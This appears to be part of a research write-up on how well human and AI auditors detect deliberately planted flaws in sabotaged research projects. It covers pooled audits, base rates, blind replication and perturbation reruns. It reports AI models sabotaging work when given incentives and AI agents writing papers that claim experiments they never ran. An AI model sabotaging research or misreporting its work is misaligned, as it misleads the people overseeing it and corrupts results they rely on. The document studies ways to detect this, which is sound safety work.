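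### Finding one flaw and missing the rest

One sabotaged record contained three major flaws and three minor ones. Within 30 minutes, all five auditors had fully identified the same major flaw, a badly chosen training setting. In the next hour, none of them even partly identified either of the other two major flaws. One auditor partly identified a minor flaw.

Correcting one major flaw leaves the others, which by definition still distort the conclusion. A team that fixed the training setting and reran the project might therefore trust the new result too much.

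Many audits were incomplete in this way. The table covers the 55 audits of sabotaged records and counts partly identified flaws as found.

| What the auditor found | Audits |
|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 22 |
| Only minor flaws | 10 |
| Some of the major flaws | 12 |
| All of the major flaws | 11 |

Only eight audits fully identified every major flaw. An auditor who has found a serious problem should therefore keep looking, or pass the project to someone who doesn't know about that problem and so won't focus on it.

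### Three short audits or one long one

The reports at 30 and 60 minutes make it possible to compare one long audit with several short ones. Shenoy and colleagues pooled the 30-minute reports that different people wrote on the same record and scored each flaw by the best answer in any of them. A full identification earned 1 point and a partial one 0.5.

| Total auditing time | Flaws | One person | Several people, 30 minutes each |
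|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | Major | 18.4% | 31.6% |
| 60 minutes | Minor | 21.6% | 25.9% |
| 90 minutes | Major | 25.2% | 39.0% |
| 90 minutes | Minor | 18.4% | 35.3% |

On major flaws, three people working for half an hour each scored 39.0%, while one person working for an hour and a half scored 25.2%. Three short audits do better because different people notice different flaws and one person gains little from the extra hour.

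A single 30-minute report scored 20.9% on major flaws, and three pooled reports scored 39.0%. If every flaw had the same chance of discovery and the auditors worked independently, three reports would score about 1 − (1 − 0.209)³, or 50%. The actual score was lower because auditors tended to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Even with all of the 90-minute reports pooled, the score for major flaws reached only 50.0%.

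### Picking out the right diagnosis

The pooled scores depend on someone being able to tell which guesses are right, which the researchers could do because they knew where the flaws were. Three auditors with five guesses each produce 15 proposed fixes. On the sabotaged records, about a quarter of the proposed fixes matched a planted flaw, so about four of the 15 would be right. On an honest record, none would be.

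The auditors' confidence was a poor guide to which fixes matched. They gave the matching fixes a median 30% chance of improving the results, compared with 20% for the others. A team would probably have to test all 15 fixes to choose between them. If each test took half an hour (an invented figure), this would take seven and a half hours, five times as long as the audits.

The audits supplied by Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that much can be lost at this stage. A single supplied audit scored 24% on average across all 33 flaws, with half credit for partial answers. Taking the better answer from the two supplied for each record would have scored 33%. The people who received them scored only 22%, and they rejected or didn't use many of the correct answers they were given. In the 93 audits where people described their tools, only 21 mentioned the supplied audits as useful.

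The comparison between long and short audits was also not randomized. Everyone knew they had 90 minutes, and someone with only 30 might read more selectively. The time limit excluded up to 45 minutes of writing per report, so three separate audits would take more of people's time than the table suggests. Part of the gain comes from three people submitting 15 guesses in total, while one person submits five. A fair test would require randomly assigning projects to one long audit or three short ones, and deciding beforehand how to combine the reports.

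Pairing people with AI also helped, but not always more than a second AI audit. A person and Fable 5.1 together scored 52.0% on major flaws. Fable 5.1 alone scored 44.1% with one audit and 55.9% with two audits that used different instructions. The best pairs combined Sol with either Astra or Fable 5.1 and scored 56.6%, perhaps because models from different families or versions make fewer of the same mistakes.

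Another option is to give each auditor a different job. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the codebases from Auditing Sabotage Bench by having many AI agents each investigate one narrowly defined way the author might have sabotaged the project. The AUROC was about 0.09 higher than with a single AI judge, a difference small enough to be noise. Having AI models debate whether the code was sabotaged brought little or no benefit.

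### When sabotage is rare

Half of the records in the experiment were sabotaged. A company that used AI agents for thousands of projects would hope for a far lower rate. Suppose that 1% of its projects are sabotaged, and that auditors flag every project they consider at least 50% likely to be sabotaged. In the experiment, this rule would have led to a flag in 30 of the 55 audits of sabotaged records (55%) and 17 of the 49 audits of honest ones (35%).

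At those rates, auditing 10,000 projects would flag about 55 of the 100 sabotaged ones and 3,435 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 55 of the 3,490 flags would be correct, so investigating them all would be a poor use of time. A flag would raise the chance that a project is sabotaged from 1% to about 1.6%, and the absence of a flag would lower it to 0.7%.

In the experiment, auditors flagged about one honest project in three. For half of their flags to be correct, they would have to flag no more than about one honest project in 180 while still catching the same share of sabotage. Auditors who knew that sabotage was rare would presumably be less suspicious, but they would then miss more of it.

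There are too few audits to show that a very high threshold works better. Auditors put the probability of sabotage at 90% or more for two sabotaged records and no honest ones. But with only 49 audits of honest records, the rule of three implies that the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, if 1% of projects were sabotaged, fewer than 1% of flags would be correct.

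Nobody knows the base rate of sabotage. *Gram* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, put Gemini models in 17 simulated situations that gave them a reason to sabotage their work, and the models misbehaved in 2% to 3% of runs. Many of these cases came from overeagerness to play a role or reach a goal. The rate in ordinary work could be much lower, since most work offers no such incentive. Even if the rate were 3%, fewer than 5% of the human auditors' flags would be correct.

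### Serious flaws that nobody planted

A real flaw in AI-run research is also weak evidence of sabotage, because such flaws are common. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had nine AI agents write follow-ups to 15 science papers, in directions proposed by the papers' own authors. Nobody told the agents to sabotage anything, but 114 of the 135 papers they wrote failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

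A paper failed the check if it failed even one item. GPT-6 Astra graded the papers, and its own passed most often, 11 out of 15. Bias toward its own work could explain some of that lead, but not why nearly every paper by most of the other agents failed.

Anyone deciding whether to rely on a result can treat an invented experiment the same way whether or not the agent meant to deceive. Intent matters more when a company decides whether to keep using the agent. An auditor can therefore report the flaw with confidence and leave intent to an investigation that covers many of the agent's projects.

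### Why surprise is weak evidence

Picking projects with surprising results for a closer audit works only if experts can usually predict honest results. For six of the honest projects, three or four researchers each predicted the answers to the main questions beforehand. On average, 40% of their answers were correct, 28% were partly correct and 33% were wrong. Ten AI models did about as well, with 34% to 47% fully correct.

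Suppose a third of honest projects and all sabotaged projects have results that surprise the experts. If 100 of 10,000 projects were sabotaged, an auditor who investigated every surprise would look at about 3,400 projects, and only about 3% of those would be sabotaged. A real saboteur might also choose a false result that people expect, and an audit of surprising projects would miss it.

The experts also disagreed about what to expect. On one project, four people's predictions scored between 32% and 81%, with half credit for partly correct answers. The auditor's choice of whom to ask would therefore have strongly affected whether the project's result looked surprising.

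### Repeating the project without seeing the result

Shenoy and colleagues suggest that a weaker AI model could audit a project by attempting it without seeing the original results, then comparing its findings with the original. This blind replication is particularly useful for catching omissions, because a replicator that designs a new experiment may include the missing part without knowing it was left out.

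Nobody has yet measured how well this works. One of the two sets of instructions for the AI auditors included a version that takes less work, in which an AI agent read the question and the report's stated aims, wrote its own plans for the experiment, and only then compared them with what the researcher had done. The agent didn't carry out its plans, and the study doesn't measure how much this step contributed.

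The main difficulty is that honest researchers often disagree. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) notes that independent teams testing the same hypothesis on the same data regularly reach conflicting conclusions. For example, 29 teams used one dataset to study whether soccer players with darker skin get more red cards. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) finds that 76% of the human analyses pointed to "yes", as did 86% of analyses by AI agents. Two human analyses chosen at random would therefore disagree about 36% of the time, and two AI analyses about 24% of the time.

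These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a disagreement with a blind replication would involve sabotage. Suppose that 1% of AI-run projects are sabotaged, that honest projects conclude "yes" 86% of the time, and that the saboteur always makes the project conclude "no". An honest AI replication would disagree with 86% of the sabotaged projects and 24% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 projects, it would disagree with 86 sabotaged projects and about 2,400 honest ones, so only 3.5% of the disagreements would involve sabotage.

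Agreement would be more informative. The replication would agree with only 14% of the sabotaged projects but 76% of the honest ones, so agreement would lower the chance of sabotage from 1% to about 0.2%. This assumes that the replicator makes its choices independently of the saboteur. If it tends to choose the same poor design, it will confirm the false result.

Further replications would be of limited help. Even if a thousand of them showed that 86% of honest analyses produce a "yes", 14% of honest projects would still produce a "no", and only about 7% of the projects that produced a "no" would be sabotaged. Replication can show that a conclusion depends on the analyst's choices, which is worth knowing before relying on it, but it can't show why the author made those choices.

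AI analyses can still disagree after the unsound ones are discarded. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes work by Bertran and colleagues in which an AI reviewer judged 86% of AI analyses to be methodologically sound. The conclusions varied about as much as those of human teams. Even among the sound analyses, they shifted with the choice of model and the role it was given.

Those analysts all worked from the same data, but a replicator who also has to build the experiment has more choices to make and more ways to fail. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an attempt to replicate 18 published studies that used language models. The attempt fully reproduced none of the studies whose code would run. If replications fail that often on ordinary published work, a failed replication is little more than a reason to look more closely at both the original study and the replication.

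### Rerunning with small changes

Another untested proposal is to rerun important experiments with small changes and check whether the results are still plausible together. If a method supposedly fails, the auditor might try it with more training data, a different model or another setting. A false result would then have to look believable in every version, which is harder to achieve than in a single experiment.

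There is a hint that this could work. The training setting that all five auditors identified may have been easy to find because the researcher had tried several values of it late in the project, and the results improved noticeably when the value changed. That improvement led the AI auditors, and later the people, to the flaw.

The method works only if the auditor changes the right thing. Rerunning inferior techniques with different settings won't reveal that the author never tried the best one. Honest results can also be fragile, so an implausible change in the results shows only that something needs explaining. As with a random sample, the auditor should choose what to vary after the author has finished, so that the author can't prepare for it.

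Shenoy and colleagues propose another test for AI authors. Researchers could train a copy of the model to believe something false about an experiment's likely result, then check whether its research choices change accordingly. An honest model might also plan differently if it expected a different result, so the test would need a comparison with models known to be honest.

A simpler next step would be to let AI auditors run experiments. In the earlier tests on finished codebases, Gemini achieved its best AUROC when it could run experiments. Fable 5.1 could not run them here but still outscored the human auditors.

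### One saboteur who knew the answer

One person planted all 33 flaws. Another saboteur might have planted flaws that are much easier or harder to find, and confidence intervals based on these projects can't account for that. Two of the 12 sabotaged records are also nearly identical. The results show that a skilled person can mislead these auditors, but are a poor guide to how often auditors would miss sabotage by an AI model.

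The saboteur had already completed the honest version of each project, which is a large advantage over most real saboteurs. An author starting on a new question usually doesn't know the true answer, and so can't be sure which false answer to aim for. Planning notes survive for ten of the sabotaged records, and in seven of those the saboteur added major flaws that were not in the plans made before the honest run, so knowing the honest result probably helped. The saboteur also had unlimited time to think.

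Other conditions favored the auditors. They knew that sabotage was common, learned the truth after each audit, and had far more time per project than a company could spare for all its research. The saboteur also had to attack every question, whereas a real one could do honest work whenever sabotage looked too risky. No human or AI identified any flaw in the attacks that the saboteur had rated hardest to catch, but those attacks still aroused suspicion, and there were only two, counting a nearly identical pair as one.

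Shenoy and colleagues believe the honest conclusions are correct, but they didn't verify them independently. As in Auditing Sabotage Bench, some of the false alarms may therefore have come from genuine errors in the honest records.

The logs also omitted the researcher's private thoughts and conversations with coding agents. A company that audits an AI author may be able to read much of the model's written reasoning. Shenoy and colleagues cite *RSI Control*, an experiment on sabotage in AI training in which access to that reasoning improved detection. Auditors with such records might do better than these 25 people, if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing.
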